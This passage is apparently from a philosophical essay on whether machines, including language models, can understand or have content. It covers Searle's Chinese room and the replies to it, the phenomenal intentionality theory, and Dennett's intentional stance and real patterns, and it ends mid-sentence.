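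Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, argue that old-fashioned symbol-processing programs have the wrong architecture for thought, and that networks modelled on the brain are more promising. Such a network transforms patterns of numbers instead of looking up rules for symbols. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, replies with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a network. None of them understands Chinese, and he sees no way for the hall as a whole to learn what any Chinese word means. He adds that a machine working one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can, so one man could do the whole job.

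The Churchlands answered that no neuron understands English either. They also calculated that a gym with one person for each neuron and one for each connection would need about 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the earth's population. That size makes the gym hard to picture, but it isn't an objection in principle.

Searle's point about computing one step at a time still matters, because today's language models are neural networks that run on digital chips. Someone with a printout of a model's parameters could do the arithmetic with a pencil. If each token took a hundred billion multiplications and she did one a second without stopping, she would need more than 3,000 years to produce one token, and she might learn nothing about what it meant. So pointing out that a language model is a network and not a rule book isn't enough to answer the narrow argument.

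But Copeland found a mistake in the way Searle extended his argument to networks. A network might understand Chinese even if a man who simulates it doesn't. Searle in particular should accept this, because he often insisted that a simulation can lack the properties of the thing it simulates.

According to the other minds reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behavior, so if a computer behaves in the same way, consistency seems to require us to say that it understands too. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say that they have mental states, not how we know that they have them. He said it couldn't just be computation and its output, because those can exist without the mental state. The distinction is fair, but that last claim is what the Chinese room was supposed to establish.

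The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty from evolution. Natural selection acts on what organisms do, so if a creature without understanding could do everything that a creature with understanding does, it is hard to see how selection could have favoured understanding. Searle could reply that selection can favour one way of producing a useful behaviour even if another would have worked just as well, provided the other never arose. Our ancestors may have come to understand things because that was how their brains produced clever behaviour.

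### How far to trust the intuition

The narrow argument's second premise is that Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. A few critics reject it outright. Larry Hauser argued that Searle might understand Chinese even if it seemed to him that he didn't, since people aren't always right about what they understand. A more common complaint is that the premise relies on an intuition about a case that nobody can properly imagine. Dennett called the story an "intuition pump". Block said in 1980 that the argument's force depended on intuitions that certain things don't think, and that good theories sometimes override such intuitions.

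Dennett also objected that the room is too slow. He thought speed was essential to intelligence, since a creature that took centuries to work out what was in front of it would not survive. Maudlin disagreed, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right, so the room's slowness matters mainly as a reason to distrust our reactions to it. People may find it obvious that the room has no understanding partly because they picture a man with a few baskets of paper, when the real job would take him longer than recorded history.

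Searle didn't think he needed a precise account of understanding. He granted that it comes in degrees, and that he understood French better than German. But he thought some things, such as his car and his adding machine, clearly understood nothing at all, and that a programmed computer was one of them.

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, objects that the argument depends on a very strong, unproved and highly questionable claim about what is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that in some possible worlds understanding emerges from sufficiently complex symbol manipulation. Even if he is right, that isn't enough to save strong AI as Searle defined it, because strong AI is the claim that anything running the right program must understand, not merely that it might.

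The Churchlands' best-known objection is to the wide argument's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic had replied that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it. The critic adds that anyone who doubts this can wave a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

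Maxwell was right. The man does produce waves, but their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵ for anyone to see them. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that he can't know, just from how the room strikes him, that manipulating symbols could never amount to meaning. They also accuse him of begging the question, because the premise about syntax already carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion.

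Searle replied that the analogy fails because light has a complete physical explanation, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers beyond causing the next step of the program. Scientists, he argued, have nothing further to discover about ones and zeros. He regarded the premise as a logical truth and supported it with a new example. In it, he decides to treat the characters in the room as chess moves, and someone looking through the window sees that she could treat them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols favours the Chinese reading over the other two.

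This is a better argument than the original story because it doesn't depend on what it would feel like to be in the room. Reinterpreting the symbols is a little harder than he suggests, since a rival reading would have to make sense of every exchange the program could produce, not just the few being considered. Still, an abstract pattern plausibly doesn't determine what its elements stand for. It is harder to say whether a running computer is only an abstract pattern.

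### Recipes and cakes

The wide argument also assumes that human minds have contents. Searle mentions critics who deny this and say that the brain, too, has only syntax. Their view implies that nobody has beliefs, so it will satisfy few people who want to know whether machines have them.

The premise that programs are formal is true of programs considered as sets of instructions, but David Chalmers used a parody to show why one can't simply apply it to computers. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. This confuses following a recipe with the recipe itself. A cook who follows the recipe mixes flour with butter and puts the mixture in a hot oven, which can produce a crumbly cake even though the written instructions aren't crumbly.

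Dennett pointed out that a program on a shelf can't add two numbers. But when a computer runs the program, voltages in millions of transistors cause changes in other voltages. Programmers describe these voltages as ones and zeros because that helps them arrange the causes in the right way. Unlike the man in the room, the transistors don't recognise symbols by their shapes. So the question is whether physical states that are organised, and perhaps connected to the world, in the right way could have content, rather than how a computer gets from syntax to semantics.

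Searle agreed that computers have causal powers. His own gave off heat and hummed. But the same program could run on beer cans wired together and powered by windmills, which would have very different causal powers. Strong AI holds that only the program matters, so its supporters can't appeal to the physics of a particular machine. Searle added that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

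However, silicon chips and beer cans that ran the same program would share a causal organisation. Their states would cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, and would have done so on other inputs too. Chalmers argued that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that sort of thing depends only on such organisation. Wetness depends on more than organisation, so a simulated storm isn't wet. Adding seems to depend only on organisation, since a machine that simulates adding has presumably added. If content is like adding, any system that runs the right program has it. If content also depends on something else, such as what the states are connected to, running the program isn't enough.

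The parody therefore doesn't show that strong AI is true. Someone who follows a cake recipe using sand doesn't get a cake. Searle can say that this is his point about brains, since the ingredients matter as well as the instructions. But he would need to say which ingredients matter for content, and why.

In the 1990s Searle went further and claimed that computation exists only relative to an observer. He said that some pattern in the movements of molecules in a wall matches the structure of the word processor Wordstar. Block, Chalmers and Haugeland answered that a matching pattern doesn't make the wall a computer. If someone had pressed a different key, a computer running Wordstar would have gone into a different state, but nothing in the wall would have changed to match.

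Dennett suspected that Searle had confused the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that consciousness of meaning can't. The man in the room is certainly not conscious of what the characters mean, but unless content requires consciousness, this doesn't show that the characters have no content for the room. Searle did hold that intentional states must be at least potentially conscious, but that further view needs its own defence.

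### What the argument leaves open

At most, the two arguments show that running a given program isn't by itself enough for understanding or content. Searle said he hadn't tried to prove that computers can't think, since he regarded the brain as a computer in a trivial sense. He also said he hadn't tried to prove that only biological systems can think, a question he considered "up for grabs".

One can accept this conclusion and still believe that many machines have states with original content. For example, two computers with identical cameras could run the same pedestrian-tracking program with the same settings, but one got its settings from training on millions of street scenes and the other got them by coincidence from a random number generator. If content depends partly on a system's history, the trained tracker might represent pedestrians while the other doesn't. Or both trackers could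 be trained, but one receives pictures from a street and the other receives random numbers. If content depends on what causes a system's states, it might be that only the first represents the people in front of it. In both cases Searle would be right that the program isn't enough, but the tracker on the street might still represent pedestrians.

Acting in the world could matter in a similar way. If a state makes a robot reach for a cup, and leads it to grasp empty air when no cup is there, that state has a role that the same pattern of numbers wouldn't have in a computer with no arm.

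Searle claimed that a thinking machine would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of the brain, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. The Churchlands asked which powers he meant, since an artificial mind presumably needn't share all of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting. They mentioned chips that the engineer Carver Mead had modelled on a cat's retina and an owl's cochlea, which responded to real light and sound without any of the brain's chemicals. Until someone knows which of the brain's powers produce content, Searle's requirement doesn't rule out much.

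### The room and current language models

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper could still dismiss the thought experiment because a program that conversed so well was science fiction. Better programs have since removed this objection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is still no consensus on whether the argument is sound. It also suggests that if models can outperform doctors at diagnosis and lawyers at argument, saying that they understand nothing looks like sour grapes.

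The same entry reports a 2024 conversation with ChatGPT, which first answered that it understood English words. A few questions later, it produced text saying that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. The entry presents this inconsistency as a sign that such systems don't yet understand language. But the inconsistency is weak evidence either way, because the model's training text presumably contained many discussions of the Chinese room, and developers also train chatbots to describe themselves in particular ways. A model could produce the denial whether or not any of its states had content.

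Recent writers who doubt that language models understand often adapt Searle's argument to systems that learn from text. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a Spanish discussion of whether such models understand language, describes a thought experiment by the linguist Emily Bender in which someone who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, is shut in a library full of Thai books. Bender argues that even with unlimited time, this person could never really understand the language, though they might notice enough patterns to produce plausible replies. This is closer to a language model than Searle's room is, because the person has to discover the patterns instead of getting them from a rule book. But it shares the original's weakness, since it relies on what a person would understand if they did the model's job.

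Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" prevents language models from connecting words to definite concepts, at least with current designs and training methods. The conclusion recalls Searle's claim that one could read the same symbols as Chinese or as chess. If the argument works, it is because the relations among words don't determine what the words refer to. It would have to work differently for a model with a camera, whose states are also related to things that aren't words.

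The field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models understand what they process, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The book notes that the models can work out much of what speakers imply, for example, that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be very good at the job. But it treats Searle's room as the classic argument against their understanding language, together with a version by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He thought that symbols must connect at some point with something outside language, such as perception or interaction with the world, to have meaning. A model that takes in images has something like a dictionary with pictures, but Searle thought that adding pictures wouldn't help.

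## Whether content requires experience

The Chinese room leaves open whether a machine with no experience could have states that are about anything. Some philosophers think it couldn't, because they hold that all content comes from consciousness. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, someone who has an experience as of a red cube represents a red cube just by having that experience. She doesn't need a causal link to cubes, or ancestors whose ability to detect cubes helped them survive.

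The theory comes in stronger and weaker forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines roughly as follows:

- Strong: all intentional states consist in experience.
- Moderate: all intentional states either consist in experience or get their content at least partly from states that do.
- Weak: some intentional states consist in experience.

Suppose that a pedestrian tracker has no experience. If the strong form is true, none of its states is about pedestrians, and we can only talk as if they were. The strong form also has trouble with ordinary human beliefs. Someone who believes that grass is green still believes it while she is thinking about lunch, yet nothing in her experience at that moment seems to correspond to the belief. David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici, who defend the strong form, accept that such a belief isn't a contentful state.

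The moderate form, which most defenders prefer, allows the tracker's states to have content only if that content comes at least partly from someone's experience. Defenders disagree about how experience gives content to other states. On some accounts, an unconscious state has content only if it can produce conscious states or interacts with them in the same mind. The tracker's states would then have only whatever content its users give them. The weak form implies nothing about the tracker, because it allows some content to be independent of experience.

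In these definitions, "all" covers only intentional states that actually exist. A defender can therefore grant that content without experience is possible, but not that any actual machine has it, because one actual tracker whose content in no way depended on experience would refute the moderate form. The restriction also affects how confident anyone should be about machines, since evidence from human minds may show only how content happens to arise in humans. To rule out content in a machine without experience, defenders need a reason to think that only experience could produce content.

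### Pictures, relatives and meatloaf

Horgan and Tienson (2002) base their case on two theses. One is that sensory states, such as colour experiences and itches, have content that is inseparable from what it is like to have them. The other is that there is something it is like to have conscious beliefs and desires, and that this phenomenal character is inseparable from their content.

To support the thesis about sensory states, they describe seeing a picture that hangs crooked. The experience itself determines that it is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. For thoughts, they use ambiguous sentences such as "Visiting relatives can be boring". The words sound the same whether the speaker is complaining about relatives who visit or about having to visit them, but hearing the sentence one way seems different from hearing it the other way. They also think there is something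 it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner.

They then imagine a creature whose experience has always been exactly like the reader's, but which might be a brain in a vat. It has the experience of seeing a crooked picture and of accepting that the picture is there. Horgan and Tienson think this is enough for it to believe that there is a crooked picture, although it has never been near one. The creature can't refer to Bill Clinton, because it has never stood in the right relation to him. It can only have thoughts that purport to be about someone of that name. So on their view, experience determines the condition something must meet for a thought to be about it, and the world determines whether anything meets that condition.

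If they are right, theories that base all content on causal connections with the world are mistaken. But not everyone gets the same result from introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was president. The first thought came with sounds and images of a televised speech and the second with nothing distinctive, so the same content didn't seem to bring the same experience. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue more generally that the theory requires phenomenal and intentional states to vary together in a way nobody has established. Georgalis (2003), in *The fiction of phenomenal intentionality*, agrees that consciousness has some role in aboutness, but argues that appeals to "what it is like" don't work for thoughts as they do for sensations.

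If both theses are true, experience is enough for some content. But it doesn't follow that content requires experience, which leaves open whether a machine without experience could have content in some other way.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The argument from determinacy is meant to show that nothing but experience could settle what a thought is about. It starts with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so both reliably cause the same brain states. Evolution doesn't favor tracking one over the other either. Kriegel explains in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* that tracking one property helps an animal as much as tracking any other property that always occurs with it. Yet people seem to think about rabbits and not about collections of undetached rabbit parts. Horgan and Tienson say this is because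 the two thoughts feel different.

Saul Kripke gave a similar example from arithmetic. Suppose that "quus" stands for an operation that works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit both "plus" and "quus", a function that matches addition for those numbers and otherwise gives 5. The same is true of a neural network trained only on such sums. Its developers could test it on 60 and 10, but if it output 5, this could be a mistake in addition or the right answer for quus, and the output alone wouldn't determine which.

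Kriegel sets out the argument from such cases to the importance of experience:

1. Only states that have their content in virtue of experience have determinate content in themselves.
2. Only states with determinate content in themselves can be the basic source of content.
3. So only states that have their content in virtue of experience can be the basic source of content.

He states the thesis behind the first premise as a necessary truth, so unlike the standard definitions of the theory, it also covers machines that nobody has built.

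It isn't clear that experience can do what the first premise requires. The argument works for abstract thoughts only if they have a rich phenomenal character of their own. Many philosophers deny this and attribute the difference between the two rabbit thoughts to inner speech or imagery. The experience of meaning "plus" would also somehow have to settle the correct answers to endlessly many sums that the person has never considered.

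The argument also commits its supporters to a form of dualism, though the theory itself does not. If the physical facts fix what someone experiences, and her experience fixes what she is thinking about, then the physical facts fix what she is thinking about. Supporters of the argument say that they don't, so they have to deny that the physical facts fix experience. Adam Pautz, who accepts the phenomenal intentionality theory, objects to the argument for related reasons. Those who think that the mind is physical will conclude that some physical fact makes thoughts determinate, and then they can't assume that a machine lacks it.

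The second premise is doubtful as well, because a state can be wrong without having finely determined content. There may be no fact about whether the tracker's state means *a person is ahead* or *undetached person parts are ahead*, but the state is wrong on either reading if the road is empty. This answer fails if there is also no fact about whether the state means *person* or *person-shaped thing*, because then there is no fact about whether it is wrong when the object ahead is a mannequin. A theory of content without experience therefore has to rule out *person-shaped thing*, but perhaps it doesn't have to rule out *undetached person parts*.

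### States that could become conscious

Searle's related argument relies on what he called aspectual shape. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent flies, although they are the same man, because she represents him in two different ways. Searle claimed that all intentional states represent things under some aspect, and that no unconscious fact about the brain or behaviour could determine which one. From this he drew his connection principle, that an unconscious state has content only if it could become conscious or at least give rise to a conscious state. On this principle, a sleeping woman can believe that Paris is in France because she could wake up and think so, but a machine that could never be conscious can't believe anything.

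But something like aspectual shape seems to occur without consciousness. Suppose a hospital's computer has two files on the same patient, one under her maiden name and one under her married name, and only one of them lists her penicillin allergy. The computer will issue a warning under one name and not the other. Searle would say, probably rightly, that the files have only derived content. Still, the example suggests that the way a system organises its information could explain why it treats one person as two. Robert Van Gulick made a more general version of this objection, arguing that Searle had built consciousness into his notion of aspectual shape. He thought that, on a less loaded notion, things other than consciousness could also explain aspectual shape.

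It's also odd that a state should get its aspectual shape from consciousness it doesn't have. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that the potential for consciousness doesn't preserve aspectual shape the way actual consciousness does. Other critics define content without mentioning consciousness. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) uses Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which explains a state's content by what the state is supposed to do.

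Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle never found a version of the principle that was both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. If the principle means only that any unconscious state could conceivably become conscious, cognitive scientists can accept it. Fodor and Lepore imagine a pill that would let people introspect the rules of their own grammar, and don't think it would refute linguistics. If the principle requires only that some other state with the same content could be conscious, the rules of grammar already meet it, because linguists have conscious thoughts about them. So to conflict with cognitive science, the principle has to require that the very same state could have been conscious.

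Fodor and Lepore doubt this stronger claim because a state's effects change when it becomes conscious. When people have a word on the tip of their tongue, their guesses tend to share its first letter and number of syllables. On one account, the brain's stored representation of the word is active, but not active enough to reach consciousness. Once it crosses that threshold, its effects are so different that the tip-of-the-tongue state might not be one that could itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. Their broader complaint is that Searle doesn't explain why content should depend on consciousness in particular.

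### An ideal interpreter

Kriegel accepts that experience is the source of content but drops the requirement that a state with content must be able to become conscious. On his view, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except those about derived content. A review of Kriegel's book *The Sources of Intentionality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the view as inspired by Dennett and Donald Davidson, with the important addition that the interpreter ascribes content consciously.

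This account doesn't seem to exclude machines. Kriegel applies it to words and pictures, which aren't minds or parts of minds, so excluding a pedestrian tracker would be arbitrary. If an ideal interpreter would take one of the tracker's states to mean that a person is ahead, that is what the state means. The interpreter needn't exist, so the state could keep its content even if the tracker's builders and users all died. Kriegel would still call this content derived, but he says the same of a person's unconscious beliefs, and few people think those are only figuratively about things.

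It is hard to say what the interpreter's consciousness contributes. She presumably decides what the tracker's states mean by looking at what causes them and how they affect the brakes. If those facts favour *person* over *mannequin*, they seem to fix the content without her. If they favour neither, it isn't clear why an ideal interpreter would choose one. Kriegel could say that the interpreter's thoughts are determinate because they are conscious, so the content she ascribes is determinate too. But that doesn't explain why she should ascribe one determinate content to the tracker rather than another.

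### Perceiving without awareness

Unconscious perception seems to provide direct evidence against the strong form of the theory. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess, they can often point to a light there or say which way it is moving. Psychologists call this blindsight. The state that guides the person's finger seems to have accuracy conditions, because the finger goes to the wrong place if the state misrepresents the light's position. Researchers disagree about whether such patients have no experience of the light or a faint one that they hesitate to report.

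Other evidence comes from processing that happens in everyone. The vision scientist David Marr proposed that the visual system constructs a "2.5D sketch", which represents the distance and slant of visible surfaces from the viewer's position. Kriegel reports Martin Davies's point that such sketches seem to have content of their own even though they couldn't become conscious in any ordinary sense. Language provides a similar example. English speakers accept "What did Mary say that John bought?" and reject "What did Mary hear the claim that John bought?" Linguists explain this by a rule about how far a question word can be from the place it belongs to. Cognitive scientists usually hold that speakers represent some such rule, though hardly any speakers could state it.

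Some defenders of the theory deny that these states have content. Searle thought this put him in conflict with cognitive science, but Mendelovici, like Horgan, Tienson and George Graham, sees no conflict. Everyone agrees that the states do a job in the brain and are related to things in the environment, so scientists can go on treating them as if they represented those things. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, a 1990 reply to Searle, Block also doubted that many cognitive scientists cared whether such states counted as mental. But treating a state as if it were wrong can't explain much. If a patient points too far to the left because his visual system has put the light too far to the left, the explanation seems to need a state that is really wrong. Defenders would have to say that the state's unusual cause and its effects on the hand are enough to explain the mistake.

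David Bourget and Pitt suggest that some of these states might be experiences the person isn't aware of. This saves the theory but makes it very hard to test. It also makes it harder to say that a machine has no experience, because if people can have experiences they can't report, the lack of any report from a car's visual system is little evidence that the system has no experience.

Bourget has also argued that low-level visual states get their content from the rest of the organism. He thinks the system that produces them wouldn't seem to represent anything if it were removed from the body. On this view, the same edge-detection process might represent edges in a person and nothing in a camera. But the removed system may seem to lack content because it no longer guides behaviour, rather than because it has lost its connection with experience. In that case, putting it in a car that uses it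 to steer might give it content.

The evidence from unconscious perception is seriously limited as a guide to machines, because blindsight patients and people who follow unconscious rules of grammar are themselves conscious. Fodor and Lepore point out that the unconscious states in cognitive science all belong, as far as anyone knows, to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. They also find it plausible that a creature that could never be conscious would have no contentful states. The evidence does undermine the idea that each contentful state must itself be an experience, but someone can accept it, reject Searle's principle, and still hold that content must belong to a mind that is sometimes conscious.

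### Representation first

Experience and content might also go together because experience is a kind of representation. On this view, called representationalism, to see a red pen is to be in a state that represents a red pen and meets some further condition, such as being available to guide beliefs. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye defended reductive versions, which explain experience in terms of representation rather than the reverse. On these versions, a pedestrian tracker could represent people without experiencing anything if its states didn't meet the further condition. If they did meet it, the tracker would also have experience.

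This view fits much of Horgan and Tienson's evidence. Charles Siewert, another defender of phenomenal intentionality, argued that if it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in front of her, her experience can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone interpreting it. Brie Gertler replied that the content might automatically produce the experience, rather than the other way round. Introspection can show that the two occur together, but it's hard to see how it could show which explains the other.

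The two reductions can't both be right, because consciousness can't explain content if content explains consciousness. But less ambitious forms of the views are compatible, and many philosophers accept both. Representationalism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, entails the weak form of the phenomenal intentionality theory, since it implies that some contentful states are experiences. Experience might also consist in the right sort of causal tracking. In that case, the theory's moderate form could be true and a machine might still get content from its causal links with the world, but it would get experience too.

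Reductive representationalists have to explain content without mentioning experience. If no such explanation succeeds, the phenomenal intentionality theory becomes much more attractive, and the failure of its rivals may well be the best argument for it.

### Copying hieroglyphs

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that experience would not be enough for content. He imagines a conscious person who deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. An Egyptologist could read the copy, but the signs mean nothing to the person who drew them.

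Krzanowski distinguishes procedural intentionality, the directedness of actions towards goals, from semantic intentionality, which involves states such as beliefs that are correct or incorrect for the system itself. The copier has the procedural kind with respect to the signs but not the semantic kind. Krzanowski therefore concludes that even if a language model were conscious and pursued goals, it wouldn't follow that it meant anything by its outputs.

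The example shows that a conscious being can produce meaningful signs without understanding them, but not that a being can be conscious without having any states with content. The copier sees a bird-shaped sign, believes that the ink is wet and remembers which line comes next, and could be wrong about any of these. Even her goal of copying accurately depends on such states, because she couldn't try to match a sign she didn't represent at all. To show that experience isn't enough for content, Krzanowski would need a subject whose experiences, like the raw feels Thomas Reid described, weren't about anything.

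A defender of phenomenal intentionality can also explain what the copier lacks. Galen Strawson compared a French speaker with someone who knows no French, both listening to the same French news broadcast. Both hear the sounds, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding them. The copier may lack that experience with hieroglyphs. If so, the example doesn't show that someone can have the relevant experience and still lack meaning.

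Krzanowski's case against current language models therefore depends mostly on his other arguments. He says that their training rewards statistical prediction rather than truth, and that it gives them no commitment to anything. He adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. This last point is a good reason not to treat fluency as proof of understanding. But it doesn't show that a model trained on real text has no states with content, because real text, unlike nonsense, has patterns that depend on how the world is. Krzanowski allows that a complex enough functional organisation could in principle give rise to standards of correctness, though he denies that present models have the mechanisms for it.

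The copier is a better guide to what a conscious language model might be like. Suppose a model's only experience were something like a faint hum that grew louder with longer inputs. The hum would have nothing to do with Paris, and the word "Paris" might mean as little to the model as a hieroglyph does to the copier.

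## The intentional stance

Dennett's account of belief leaves out experience. He thinks that whether something has beliefs depends on how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it has them.

### Three ways to predict a machine

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behavior from what it is made of, what is acting on it and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, one has to go back to the physical stance.

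Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a system treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do what would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a mistake passed on by a friend.

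People take the intentional stance all the time. Suppose someone overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone, telling her husband to pick up a bottle of wine because he is bringing his boss home within the hour. The listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying wine. To make the same prediction from physics, the listener would have to calculate every turn and near miss on the way.

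Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Its beliefs are those included in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

A thermostat barely qualifies as an intentional system. We can predict that it will start the boiler by assuming that it believes the room is cold and wants the room warmer, but anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can make the same prediction from the design stance. Predicting a chess program's moves by tracing the currents through its transistors is hopeless, and working through its code by hand is nearly so. But an opponent who assumes that the program wants to win and that it knows where the pieces are can rule out most of its legal moves with little effort. This usually leaves about half a dozen reasonable moves, though she often can't tell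 which of them it will choose.

Dennett also uses the thermostat to illustrate his view of how content becomes more specific. The same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. But suppose engineers give it a camera that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy the boiler's fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without extensive changes. Eventually nobody can think of another setting in which it would work, and Dennett is then happy to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats. He thinks there is no single point at which real representation begins.

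Dennett holds that the intentional stance picks out patterns in behaviour that are there whether or not an observer notices them. An obvious objection is that the stance only makes up for human ignorance, since an engineer doesn't need it for a thermostat and sufficiently clever Martians might not need it for people. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict from physics exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

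### What makes a pattern real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every element. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots takes 900 bits. If every row repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, stating that rule is much shorter.

Now suppose the printer gets nine dots wrong. One can still send the rule, followed by a list of exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits, and the whole message is still far shorter than 900 bits. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data, including any exceptions, is shorter than the data themselves, whether or not anyone has found that description.

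The saving shrinks as the errors increase. If each dot independently has a probability p of being wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

This comes to about 730 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, so describing the stripes still saves some bits. When half are wrong, it comes to 900 bits and there is no longer any pattern.

Dennett applies the test to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. These rules are the whole physics of this world, and anyone can see all of it. Yet one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such cells and have it play chess. A related machine that also copies itself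 would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, they would fill a screen three kilometres across.

Someone who realised that the machine was playing chess could predict its future by working out White's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, because the chess program might be flawed or stray cells might drift in and break the machine. But she would have a far shorter description of what was happening, in a world that its physics described completely.

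### Neither sentences in the head nor fictions

Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour comes from a matching pattern in their brains, with beliefs encoded in something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett thinks this treats two empirical claims as one. The first, which he considers beyond serious doubt, is that behaviour has a pattern that the intentional stance picks out. The second is that structures in the head mirror that pattern. In 1981 he thought some loose version of the second claim would turn out to be true, but he denied that it had to be. The shape of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and behaviour might similarly have a pattern without a matching one in the brain.

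Dennett also rejects the idea that beliefs are useful fictions. He compares a belief to an object's centre of gravity, which is an abstract point rather than a piece of matter. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. Centres of gravity are worth talking about because they help physicists describe real forces, and beliefs likewise help people predict one another. Richard Rorty might have said that this success is only an agreement among people who play the same game. Dennett answers that astrology also has a following, and some people have got rich by selling its predictions, but nobody has by betting on them.

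Dennett's realism is nonetheless milder than most. Two people could each interpret a friend in a way that predicts her behavior well over the years, yet disagree about what she'll do on certain occasions. Each would be right on some of those occasions and attribute the errors to noise. If neither interpretation could be improved, Dennett thinks there would be no deeper fact about which one described the friend's real beliefs. Donald Davidson, who held a similar view, compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because the choice of scale never changes a prediction about the weather.

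Dennett thinks anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything. An electrician once explained to him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground, and saying this did not commit the electrician to the view that lightning really has desires. But whether the stance succeeds, and how well, is in Dennett's words "perfectly objective", and if it succeeds richly enough, he thinks the system really does have beliefs. Many readers instead take him to be making no claim about what a system really has. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the stance as a practical strategy "without any metaphysical implication". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attributes to it roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett rejected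 this kind of reading, though he admitted that his earlier presentations had sometimes invited it.

Tyler Millhouse argues in *Really Real Patterns* (2022) that it is unclear how much realism this amounts to. He proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If a short program could do the interpreting, the system has the pattern. This would help with Searle's example of the wall and the word processor, since a program that translated the movements of the wall's molecules into the states of Wordstar would presumably be enormously long.

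### Agents, devices and stored moves

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the stance into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve goals, with the hypothesis that it is a device, which doesn't. To work out what goals would explain the system's behaviour, they use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's aims from its actions. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds:

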